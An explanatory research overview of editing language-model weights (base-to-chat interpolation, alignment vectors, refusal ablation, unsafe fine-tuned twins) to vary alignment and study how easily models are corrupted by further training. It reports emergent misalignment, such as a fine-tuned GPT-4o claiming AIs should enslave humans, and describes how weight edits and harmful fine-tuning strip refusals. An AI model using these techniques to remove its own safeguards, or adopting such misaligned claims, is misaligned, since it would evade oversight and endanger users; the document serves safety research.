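# Weight interpolation, alignment vectors and refusal ablation as ways to vary alignment at fixed capability

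## Why capability and alignment training are hard to tell apart

Weight interpolation, alignment vectors and refusal ablation are ways to edit a trained language model to make it more or less aligned without further training. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and its weights are the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Weight interpolation blends a model's weights from before and after alignment training. An alignment vector is the difference in weights between an aligned model and a less aligned one, and a researcher can add more of it or subtract it. Refusal ablation removes a direction in the model's internal activity that separates requests it refuses from those it answers.

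Researchers are interested in these edits because some models are much easier than others to corrupt with further training, and it is unclear why. In several studies, the easier ones are bigger, newer and better behaved. They may be easier to corrupt because they are more capable, or because they have had more alignment training and so have more of it to lose. Comparing released models cannot settle this, partly because of how developers make them.

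### From base model to chat model

Developers first train a base model to predict a very large amount of text. It knows a great deal, but it continues text instead of answering questions, and developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training then turns it into a chat model, which papers also call an "instruct" or "aligned" model. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, it sees pairs of answers and becomes more likely to give answers like the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

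Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, usually happens within these stages rather than in a separate one. This is easy to see in the Olmo 3 models, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and the intermediate model for every step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an instruction-tuning dataset of about 2.15 million prompts, of which about 5% are safety prompts. The rest cover mathematics, code, science, conversation and other subjects. The model therefore learns to refuse harmful requests and to solve equations in the same run.

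The scores of the 7-billion-parameter chat model (parameters are weights, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size) moved like this from stage to stage:

| Test, in % | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
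| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used a separate AI judge to test the same series for safety. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Instruction tuning cut that to 3.0%, preference training raised it again, and the finished model was at 3.9%. On another set, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and ended at 9.8%. Between instruction tuning and the end of post-training, the model gained 22 points in mathematics while its rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate roughly doubled.

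Safety data can also change test scores directly. While choosing their mixture, Ettinger and colleagues added safety examples to a trial mix for an earlier model, Olmo 2. The average over eight tests fell from 29.0 to 27.0, and one coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. Extra data on following precise instructions lowered the coding score almost as much, so the drop probably comes from changing the mix in general, not from safety data in particular. Either way, the training stages of Olmo 3 don't change alignment alone.

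### Induced misalignment and susceptibility

Further training can undo a chat model's good conduct. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset, and anyone who has the weights or pays for a company's fine-tuning service can do it with their own data. Induced misalignment is harmful or misaligned behaviour caused by this training, and two kinds matter here.

Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning a chat model on only a few harmful examples largely undid its safety training, so that it answered harmful requests in general.

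The other is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data leads to broad misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues also compared the two kinds of damage. Models fine-tuned on insecure code still mostly refused openly harmful requests but misbehaved elsewhere, whereas models fine-tuned to drop their refusals complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misbehaviour.

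Susceptibility is how much misalignment a fixed amount of such further training produces. It is a change, so it needs a starting point, and the choice of measure matters more than one might expect. The obvious measure is the rate of misaligned answers after the training minus the rate before. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who use it to rank open models, divide that difference by the room the model had left to get worse:

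Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate before and r′ the rate after. A rise from 5% to 24% and a rise from 50% to 60% both give Δ = 0.2, though the first is 19 points and the second is 10. This matters when the models being compared differ in alignment by design, because a poorly aligned model starts with a high r. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) instead fine-tune one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then measure the difference in their alignment scores. This removes the general degradation that any fine-tuning causes.

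### The confound

Betley and colleagues report that emergent misalignment depends strongly on a model's ability. It is nearly absent in weaker recent models, but appears in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and about 50% from the later GPT-4.1. The increase could come from greater capability or from different training, because GPT-4.1 is a separate model with its own training history. Models that differ in size, family or release date generally differ in both capability and alignment training. The two are therefore confounded, and comparing such models cannot show which one caused a difference in misalignment.

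The clearest sign that both causes may be at work comes from Schreiber and Goldstein, who gave GPT-4o and twelve open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters the same kind of fine-tuning. Larger models became more misaligned (r = 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment, with a correlation of magnitude 0.60 that barely changed after controlling for size.

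I would not rely heavily on either correlation. Only two of the twelve open models became misaligned on both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters, so the size correlation depends on a few very large models. A model that starts near the top of a ten-point scale can also drop further, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the second correlation may reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning of any kind.

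Model family also seems to matter. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned nine models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment rose only weakly with size, and Google's Gemma models showed less of it than the Qwen and Llama models on every dataset. Domingues and colleagues studied eight open models and found no clear relationship with size.

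### Comparisons that hold more fixed

Some experiments come closer to separating the two causes, but their results disagree. The simplest approach is to corrupt both a base model and the chat model made from it, since they share a size and a pretraining run. When Schreiber and Goldstein did this with DeepSeek-V3.1, the chat model lost about twice as much alignment as the base model (3.74 points against 1.82). In their 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair, however, the base model became misaligned in one of two runs and the chat model in neither. Betley and colleagues also found more misalignment in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, than in its chat version. They warn against trusting the absolute figures, because the base model answered everything in code, which made it hard to distinguish insecure code from misaligned speech.

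*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with a "helpful-only" version whose post-training data contained no safety-relevant queries or refusals. Researchers outside the company rarely have access to such models. After supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, the two were about equally misaligned. When the team repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning on a different model, o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They guess that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers.

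That is the opposite of "the more aligned, the harder they fall". But the helpful-only GPT-4o was also rewarded in training for answering every query, so it differs from the safety-trained GPT-4o in more than its lack of safety training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) introduced the difference earlier, by giving four models different pretraining data. Some of the models were much less misaligned than others at the start. All four became misaligned after each of three kinds of bad fine-tuning, and their answers ended up comparably extreme. If the end points really are equal, the model that started out least misaligned changed the most, so a measure of change will rank it as the most susceptible. One could equally describe the same result as initial alignment making no difference to where a model ends up.

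### One model, several doses

All of these comparisons use a few fixed versions, which often differ in more than alignment. The remedy under study is to make several versions of a single model with different degrees of alignment but the same capability, then give them all the same further training. If susceptibility rises steadily with the degree of alignment, alignment training is at least part of the cause. If it stays flat, capability is the more likely cause. Testing several degrees of alignment is useful because two points cannot distinguish a gradual effect from a sudden one.

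"The same later training" is a strict condition. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content, and misalignment dropped by an average of 52.5%. They also found that models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data in the starting model's internal representations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Schreiber and Goldstein removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's induced misalignment only by cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 0.03 of the default. Differences of this size could easily be larger than the effect of alignment, so the data, its format, the number of steps and the learning rate all have to match.

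The finding about distance raises another concern, because editing the weights may shift the model's representations, and the same training data would then be closer to the test questions for one version of the model than for another.

The remedy makes three demands on the edit itself:

- There has to be a dial that moves alignment, ideally in small steps and in one direction. The Olmo 3 stages fail here, since the unsafe rate fell and then rose again.
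- Capability must not move with the dial. Olmo 3 fails here too, and by a wide margin. An edit that made a model both less aligned and worse at reasoning would only rebuild the confound inside a single model.
- The models in between have to behave like real models. No developer trained them, and a set of weights halfway between two working models need not itself work. A version that rambles may look safe because it never manages a harmful answer, or misaligned because a judge misreads its confusion.

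### What "alignment" can mean

So far "alignment" has stood for several things that post-training teaches together. It can mean refusing harmful requests, following instructions, or behaving honestly and benignly when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A model can have some of these without the others. The helpful-only GPT-4o follows instructions without the usual refusals, and before its bad fine-tuning it misbehaved only in a few narrow areas. Models trained on insecure code keep most of their refusals but lose the benign conduct. Honesty and benign conduct can also be damaged separately. Schreiber and Goldstein found 15 cases in which truthfulness or general alignment suffered, and both suffered in only 5. Some of this behavior is present before post-training, since the Olmo 3 base model already gave no unsafe answer to about three in five harmful requests.

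Instruction following is hard to classify because it is also a skill. Domingues and colleagues use IFEval, the test of precise instructions in the table above, as one of their three measures of capability. Moving a chat model back towards its base model would lower its IFEval score, and whether that counts as a loss of alignment or of capability depends on how the experimenter defines them.

A method for varying alignment may therefore change one kind of alignment and not the others. Refusal ablation is designed to remove refusals, whereas interpolating between base and chat weights affects everything post-training changed, including mathematical ability. If a model without its refusals were as easy to corrupt as the original, that would be evidence against refusal training as the cause of fragility, but it would leave open whether training in instruction following or honesty makes a model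 more fragile.

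## Mixing base and chat weights, and what happens to refusals

Interpolation is the simplest of the three edits. It needs no data, only the weights of a base model and its chat version, and many developers publish both.

### How the blend works

A chat model has the same list of weights as its base model, with the numbers slightly changed. Interpolation averages the two lists, weight by weight:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_base + λ · θ_chat

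Here θ is the list of all the weights, and λ, the interpolation coefficient, is the share that comes from the chat model. The formula gives the base model at λ = 0 and the chat model at λ = 1. For example, a toy model might have two weights, which are 0.40 and −1.20 in the base version and 0.50 and −1.00 in the chat version. The blend's weights are then 0.425 and −1.15 at λ = 0.25, and 0.45 and −1.10 at λ = 0.5.

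The same formula can be rearranged as θ_base + λ(θ_chat − θ_base), which moves every weight a fraction λ of the way from the base model to the chat model. Values above 1 go past the chat model, which amounts to adding an alignment vector. The two models must have the same shape, but some chat models have extra vocabulary entries that mark who is speaking. The base model has nothing to average these with, so the experimenter has to decide what to do with them.

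Some people use spherical interpolation instead, which follows an arc rather than a straight line:

θ(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · θ_base + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · θ_chat

Ω is the angle between the two lists of weights, drawn as arrows from zero. The midpoint on the arc is longer than the midpoint on the line by a factor of 1/cos(Ω/2). In the toy model the angle is about 8 degrees, so the midpoint on the arc is (0.4511, −1.1028) instead of (0.45, −1.10), a difference of a quarter of a percent. At 90 degrees it would be 41% longer, so the choice of method matters when the arrows point in very different directions. A chat model's weights usually stay close to its base model's, so the angle is small and the two methods give almost the same weights.

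### Why an average of two models can work

Averaging the weights of two working networks often produces a network that doesn't work. Suppose one network has a unit that responds to French next to a unit that responds to computer code, and a second network, trained separately, has the same two units in the opposite order. In their average, each unit responds equally to French and code, so the network can no longer tell the two apart.

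A chat model avoids this problem because developers train it starting from the base model's weights. The French unit is in the same place, slightly adjusted. If the adjustments are small enough, the network's outputs change roughly in proportion to them, and a mix of the two models' weights should behave like something between the base model and the chat model.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) provide some direct support for this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on an artificial language, then gave copies of one instruction-following model three different kinds of safety training. Blends of any two of the resulting models kept working on harmless inputs at every mixing ratio. However, the models and their vocabulary were tiny, and the safety training was short compared with the full training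 that turns a base model into a modern chat model.

The argument gets weaker the further post-training moves the weights. Long reinforcement learning could move a chat model so far from its base model that some of the weights interpolated between them work badly.

### Refusals between Llama 2 and its chat version

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, seem to have been the first to directly measure refusals along this line. They interpolated between Meta's Llama-2-7B and its chat version in 20 steps. At each step they gave the model the first 80 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard set, with randomness switched off so that the same model always gave the same answer. A program then searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals. The attack success rate is the share of answers without such a phrase.

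They tested each mixture of base and chat weights twice, using a different prompt format each time. Chat models read a conversation inside a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and often opens with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). Base models aren't trained on that template, so one run used the chat model's template and the other presented each request as plain text to continue.

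In both runs the chat model's attack success rate was far below the base model's. With the chat template, models close to the chat model were just as safe as the chat model itself. This surprised Peng and colleagues, because a handful of harmful training examples is enough to break a chat model, which might suggest that any change to its weights would make it less safe.

This result comes from one pair of 7-billion-parameter 2023 models, and Peng and colleagues show it as a plotted curve, so it is better evidence for the curve's shape than for the exact λ at which refusals drop off.

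#### The base model that seemed to refuse

At the other end, the base model scored below 100% attack success when it was given the chat template, because it sometimes repeated the system prompt. Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content", and the program counted the repeated text as a refusal.

The artefact could badly distort a dose-response experiment. If the base model seems to refuse, say, 30% of requests because it repeats its instructions, a model blended with a small share of chat weights might seem to refuse fewer because it has learned to answer. The measured refusal rate would then fall before it rose, and an experimenter could conclude that a little alignment makes a model less safe.

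Changing the prompt format partway along the line would be worse still, because the weights and the format would then change together, so the format has to be the same at every λ. Even a fixed format will suit one end better than the other, since the template is unfamiliar to the base model and plain text is unusual for the chat model. Running both formats, as Peng and colleagues did, shows how much of the curve depends on the choice. It also helps to read some of the answers, or to have a second model judge whether each one is actually harmful.

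### Random directions and the safety basin

The flat stretch led Peng and colleagues to try other directions. They moved all of a chat model's weights in a random direction, scaled layer by layer so that a step of 0.1 changes each layer by 10% of its size.

They did this for four chat models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5) and found the same pattern each time. Small random changes left refusals intact, but beyond a certain distance refusals collapsed almost completely, in nearly a single step. They named the safe region the safety basin. Its depth and width vary between models, and it was wider for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model than for the 7-billion one.

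On three subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Llama-2-7B-chat's scores changed gradually as it moved away from its original weights. Peng and colleagues say that performance peaks at the original weights, but their detailed results don't fully support this. The algebra score was as high at a step of 0.2 as at the start, and the score on US foreign policy was slightly better at 0.15. The paper also tested only one random direction. The contrast between a sudden drop in safety and a gradual change in capability still looks real, but the evidence that the original weights are best is weaker.

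The sample answers from Llama-2-7B-chat show what the difference looks like in practice. Peng and colleagues asked for the answer to a simple word problem about a company's spending, and for a tutorial on making computer viruses:

| Position on the random line | Word problem | Virus tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Correct | Starts to write it |
| 0 (original) | Correct | Refuses |
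| +0.25 | Says the question is unclear | Refuses |
| +0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

At −0.25 the model no longer refuses but can still do arithmetic, while at +0.25 it still refuses but has apparently lost the arithmetic.

The two ends of the table also show a weakness in counting refusals by keyword. Gibberish contains no apology, so the program is likely to count it as a successful attack, even though it wouldn't help anyone make a virus. Peng and colleagues checked for this and found that the model still wrote fluently up to a step of about 0.4, well past the point where refusals collapsed. They also repeated the test with a separate safety model as the judge, and with a different set of harmful requests, and got results with a similar shape. However, they ran these checks on random directions, and used only the keyword count on the line from base to chat.

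#### What can move the edge

The edge of the basin depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues compare basins using the VISAGE score, which is the margin of safety (100 minus the attack success rate) averaged over randomly changed copies of a model. They propose it as a predictor of how much damage fine-tuning will do. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1, an older model, scored 74.1 with its default system prompt, 20.8 with no system prompt and 85.7 with Llama 2's. Removing the system prompt from Llama-2-7B-chat only lowered its score from 85.3 to 80.7. An experimenter who drops the system prompt to avoid the parroting problem may therefore get a very different curve, depending on the model.

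How refusals respond to weight changes also depends on the kind of request. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing. When Peng and colleagues tried some that were known to work on Llama-2-7B-chat, small random changes to the weights made several of them fail. The test was small, with only six prompts available, four of which worked on the original model. But it suggests that the flat region applies to plain harmful requests, and that a blended model could match the chat model on those while responding differently to jailbreaks.

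Newer models have basins as well. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports VISAGE scores of 78.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 67.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, using 100 random directions for each model. After fine-tuning on 3,000 harmless examples, selected because they produced the largest gradients, both scores fell to about 49. This shows that a basin can shrink without any harmful data, but the measurements cover random directions, not the line from base to chat. Refusal curves along that line are hard to find for models from 2025 and 2026, which often go through much more reinforcement learning than Llama 2 did, so it is unclear whether their curves have the same shape.

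### Along the alignment direction and across it

A random direction is a poor guide to the line between base and chat, because that line isn't random. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, compared two specific directions. One is the alignment direction, which is the chat model's weights minus the base model's. The other is a harmful direction, which they got by fine-tuning the chat model on harmful examples and subtracting the original chat weights. Then they measured how far they could move each model before it stopped being safe:

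| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this a narrow safety basin, long in one direction and thin in the other. At first sight, this suggests that a model can move far along the interpolation line before its refusals break.

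I don't think the numbers can carry that conclusion, for two reasons.

The first is the sign, because Yang and colleagues report the largest distance in absolute terms, without saying on which side of the chat model it lies. Moving along the alignment direction leads either back towards the base model or past the chat model, to λ above 1. The base model mostly answers harmful requests, so the safe stretch must end somewhere on the way back to it, but there is no such limit on the other side. The large distances could therefore come entirely from λ above 1, which interpolation doesn't cover.

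The second is the scale, because a distance of 0.129 doesn't mean 12.9% of the way to the base model. Yang and colleagues rescale their directions to match the size of the model's weights, as Peng and colleagues did for random ones. If the difference between base and chat weights were 5% of the size of the weights, moving back by 0.05 would reach the base model, and 0.129 would go well beyond it. If they rescale each layer separately, as their description suggests, they also exaggerate the changes to layers that post-training barely touched, and the line may not pass through the base model. Converting their figures into values of λ would require the size of the difference and the signed curve.

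They also found that the harmful direction is almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 (1 would mean the same direction and −1 the opposite one). So harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply undo alignment training, which would push the model back towards the base model and give a similarity close to −1. The result shows little else about what harmful fine-tuning does, because unrelated directions in such a large space are usually close to right angles anyway.

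A model's outputs can become more like its base model's without its weights moving back along the line toward the base weights. Bach and colleagues found that training examples that pushed hardest on the weights left Qwen2.5's outputs closer to its base model's than more moderate examples did. Those examples also pushed the final layer slightly more toward the base weights, but they had no such effect in the middle layers.

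### Starting from an instruction-tuned model

Interpolating from base to chat weights changes refusals along with everything else that post-training teaches. One way to better isolate safety training is to start with a model that already follows instructions but hasn't had safety training, and interpolate to its safety-trained version. Jain and colleagues did this with their small models.

In their artificial language, certain instructions were unsafe only with certain kinds of text, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but harmful with "bomb". Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe combinations with a special "null" output, which serves as a refusal. They then moved from the instruction-tuned weights towards the safety-tuned weights in steps of a quarter of the distance, and continued in smaller steps to 1.5 times the distance.

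As the weights moved along this path, the model's internal activity for safe and unsafe inputs grew further apart, while its behaviour on safe inputs stayed essentially the same. This comes close to varying alignment while holding capability fixed. However, the experiment used a toy language in which the model had only one thing to learn from safety training, so results from a real model would probably be less clean.

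Repeating this with a real model also requires a version that has had instruction tuning but no safety training. Even Olmo 3 doesn't offer one, since its instruction-tuning data includes safety prompts. For most models, researchers would have to train the pair themselves, which gives up the main attraction of interpolation.

Jain and colleagues also studied the full line from Llama-2-7B to its chat version, but they measured internal activity instead of refusals. They compared each request's distance from the average harmful request with its distance from the average harmless one. By this measure, harmful and harmless requests moved steadily further apart as λ rose, including past the chat model. So the internal difference seems to grow gradually along the same line where Peng and colleagues report that refusals are flat near the chat end.

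### Why refusals might move in a step

These two results fit together if a refusal works like a threshold. A model writes its answer one piece at a time, and the opening largely decides the rest: after "I cannot" a refusal follows, and after "Sure, here is" an answer usually does. Imagine a score for how strongly the model favours the refusing opening over the complying one, where zero means that they are equally likely. Suppose that for some request the score is −6 in the base model, 14 in the chat model, and rises evenly in between. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The chance of a refusal is then 1/(1 + e^(−score)):

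| λ | Score | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | −2 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 14 | over 99.99% |

Almost all the change in the refusal rate happens between 0.2 and 0.4. After that the score keeps rising, but the refusal rate has hardly any room to rise. The change is even sharper without random sampling, as in the experiments of Peng and colleagues, because the model always takes the likelier opening and flips from answering to refusing at exactly 0.3. Each of 80 requests would have its own flipping point, and the curve would be steep if those points were close together. Neither team tested this explanation, and other mechanisms could produce the same shape.

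The score doesn't have to rise evenly either. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying some blocks of weights from an aligned model into its unaligned counterpart, for two pairs of models. This sets λ to 1 for those weights and leaves it at 0 for the rest. Copying the MLP layers, which process each piece of text separately, restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention layers, which pass information between pieces of text. But adding more aligned blocks sometimes made the model refuse less. If the parts interact like that, a blended model might also refuse less at some higher value of λ, and only measuring its refusals would show whether it does.

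### Setting the dial

An experiment that treats models at λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as five doses of alignment may compare only three distinct levels of refusal. With the invented numbers above, the refusal rates would be 0.2%, 27%, 98%, and practically 100% for both λ = 0.75 and λ = 1, so the last three models can't be told apart by their refusals. If those three turned out to be equally easy to corrupt, that wouldn't show that alignment makes no difference, because refusal hardly varied between them.

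Choosing the models by their refusal rate is better. In the same example, refusal rates of 25%, 50% and 75% would require λ of about 0.245, 0.3 and 0.355, all within about a tenth of λ's range. An experimenter would first sweep λ coarsely to find where refusals change, then test more finely there, using the same prompt format throughout, and pick the models from the measured curve.

This takes more requests than Peng and colleagues used. With 80 requests and a true refusal rate of 50%, the measured rate is typically off by about 5.6 percentage points, too much to tell neighbouring models apart. With all 520 AdvBench requests, the error falls to about 2.2 points. Randomly sampling several answers to each request would also help, since a request that the model refuses six times out of ten would then count as 60% refused instead of 100%.

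Models that match on refusals can still differ in other ways. Blends at λ = 0.6 and λ = 1 may both refuse every request, but the first has only 60% of every other change that post-training made, and it may be closer to the edge of the basin. If it turns out to be easier to corrupt, either difference could be the cause, and you can't tell which from the refusal rate.

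## Adding and subtracting an alignment vector

An alignment vector is a list with one number for every weight, the aligned model's value minus that of a less aligned model, which serves as the reference:

τ = θ_aligned − θ_reference

The edit then adds some multiple of that list to a model's weights:

θ′ = θ + kτ

A positive k should make the model more aligned, and a negative k should make it less aligned. The toy chat model used earlier had weights of 0.50 and −1.00, and its base model had 0.40 and −1.20, so the alignment vector (chat minus base) is (0.10, 0.20). Adding half of it to the chat model gives 0.55 and −0.90. Subtracting half gives 0.45 and −1.10, which is the same as the blend at λ = 0.5.

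This always happens when the base model is the reference and the experimenter edits the chat model. Subtracting (1 − λ) times the vector gives

θ_chat − (1 − λ)(θ_chat − θ_base) = (1 − λ) · θ_base + λ · θ_chat

and the right-hand side is the interpolation formula. In this case k is just λ − 1, so k = −0.25 is the blend at λ = 0.75, k = −1 is the base model, and k = 0.5 is a point beyond the chat model at λ = 1.5.

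With those two models, adding an alignment vector is just interpolation written differently. The vector becomes useful when the experimenter picks a different reference, which changes what scaling the vector controls, or adds it to a third model that isn't on the line between them. The third model's weights need the same shape as those of the other two, and it should descend from the same base model, since otherwise its units won't match the ones the vector adjusts.

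### The base model as reference

With the base model as reference, the vector holds everything that post-training changed. To build a chat model in Traditional Chinese, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, continued pretraining the base model Llama-2-13B on 3.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Chinese text. Then, instead of doing instruction and preference training, they subtracted the weights of Llama-2-13B from those of Meta's chat version and added the difference to the result.

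The resulting model could chat. GPT-4 graded its answers to 80 Chinese questions at 7.03 out of 10 on average, against 6.13 for a version the team fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers. The vector also seemed to help with multi-turn conversations. In one example, a model with the vector recalled a phrase the user had asked it to remember, while a model given the same Chinese training but starting from Llama-2-chat did not.

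It also brought something nobody wanted, which was the habit of answering in English. The team saw this most clearly when they added the vector to Chinese-LLaMA, a Chinese model from another group, and to a version of it that had already had instruction tuning. They tried the vector at full and half strength. Insults are one of the seven categories in their safety test:

| Edited model | k | Instruction following (0–10) | Unsafe answers, insults | Safety answers in Chinese |
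|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA | 0.5 | 4.61 | 47.5% | 99.9% |
| Chinese-LLaMA | 1 | 7.07 | 2.5% | 20.9% |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0 | 7.58 | 5.0% | 100% |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.5 | 7.89 | 1.5% | 100% |
| Instruction-tuned version | 1 | 7.86 | 2.0% | 48.1% |

In the first model, raising k from 0.5 to 1 made the answers safer, made the model much better at following instructions, and switched most of its answers to English. Using this vector to vary alignment would change all three together. The instruction-tuned version barely changed in safety or skill over the same range, probably because it could already follow instructions and had few unsafe answers left to eliminate. A strength of k = 0.5 was therefore enough for the instruction-tuned version but far too low for the first model.

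Huang and colleagues also used a large Chinese multiple-choice exam to test whether adding the vector damaged the model's knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.91% without the vector and 26.93% with it. This is only weak evidence that the vector does no damage, because guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so the model's score had little room to fall.

*ParamΔ for Direct Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to update models, adding the difference between post-trained and base weights to a newly updated base model with no further training. This appeals to developers because the vector transfers all the gains from post-training, in reasoning as well as instruction following and alignment. Transferring them together is a problem for an experimenter who wants to hold capability fixed.

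### The instruction-tuned model as reference

Some developers also publish the checkpoint from after instruction tuning but before preference training. Using it as the reference leaves instruction tuning out of the vector and makes the vector far shorter.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, measured how much shorter for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model from Hugging Face. The length of a vector here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, known as the Frobenius norm:

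| From | To | Length of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Instruction-tuned | 0.9882 |
| Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | 0.0357 |
| Base | Preference-trained | 0.9889 |

The preference step is about 28 times shorter than the instruction-tuning step. The three lengths also form a triangle, so the law of cosines gives the angle φ between the directions of the two steps:

0.9889² = 0.9882² + 0.0357² + 2 · 0.9882 · 0.0357 · cos φ

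This gives a cos φ of about 0.0016, or an angle of 89.9 degrees. Because the printed lengths have only four decimals, the true cosine could be anywhere from about −0.001 to 0.004, but every value in that range corresponds to almost exactly a right angle. The figures are also rough because Zheng and colleagues define the length for one block of weights at a time but print a single number for the whole model, which looks like an average over blocks. The law of cosines holds exactly within each block, but only approximately for averages.

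The right angle means that preference training didn't just push Zephyr further in the direction that instruction tuning had taken it. As with the harmful direction, a right angle in so large a space doesn't mean much more than that. It does matter for the dial, though. Moving the finished model 0.0357 back towards the base model (λ = 0.964) undoes 3.6% of both instruction tuning and preference training. Subtracting the preference vector instead (k = −1) moves the weights exactly as far but undoes all of the preference training and none of the instruction tuning.

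The shorter vector still isn't a pure alignment vector, and for Zephyr it is hardly a safety vector. Zephyr's preference data, UltraFeedback, contains answers to a wide range of instructions, with GPT-4's judgement of which is better, and the recipe has no separate safety stage. The training mostly rewards helpfulness, and to some extent length, because the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. Subtracting the vector from Zephyr would make it a less pleasing assistant, and probably a terser one, without necessarily making it more willing to help with a crime. A model whose preference data includes many refusals would give a different vector. In Olmo 3, much of the safety training happens during instruction tuning, so the preference vector would miss it.

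### An unsafe twin as reference

A more direct approach is to create the reference model by fine-tuning a copy of the chat model on harmful examples until it answers harmful requests. Subtracting the copy's weights from the original's gives the alignment vector. The two models differ by one short round of training, so the vector should contain little of the mathematics, conversation skills and languages that post-training added.

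The harmful direction that Yang and colleagues measured is this vector with the sign reversed, and it was nearly perpendicular to the chat-minus-base direction. Two researchers could therefore both report results for "the alignment vector" but be using nearly perpendicular vectors, because one took the base model as the reference and the other took an unsafe twin.

The twin's vector also contains whatever else the twin learned from the harmful examples. If they are all short pieces of advice, the vector includes a shift towards that format. It also includes any general degradation from fine-tuning. The kind of alignment the vector affects depends on the choice of examples, since training on insecure code and training against refusals do different damage.

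A worse problem for a susceptibility experiment is circularity. Harmful fine-tuning has already partly corrupted a model that is part of the way to the unsafe twin. If more training on similar data then corrupts it further quickly, the second round of training may only be continuing the first. We would learn nothing about a model that had received less alignment training to begin with.

Using OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o as the reference would avoid the circularity, because nobody corrupted it after alignment. However, it was rewarded for answering every query, and the vector would also include the effect of that reward.

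### A contrastive pair as reference

Contrastive weight steering, a method from 2025, uses two small fine-tunes, one towards a trait and the other towards its opposite. It works like this:

1. Start from a model θ₀ and a set of simple questions.
2. Have a model answer them under a system prompt that asks for the trait, say sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and again under one that asks for the opposite.
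3. Delete the system prompts, so that only the questions and answers remain.
4. Fine-tune one copy of θ₀ on the answers that show the trait, which gives θ₊, and another copy on the opposite answers, which gives θ₋. The developers of the method use LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights rather than every weight.
5. Subtract one from the other: w = θ₊ − θ₋.
6. Add a multiple of w to θ₀, or to another model fine-tuned from it.

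Deleting the system prompt makes the model learn the trait as its default behaviour. If the prompt stayed in, the model could learn to be sycophantic only when told to be.

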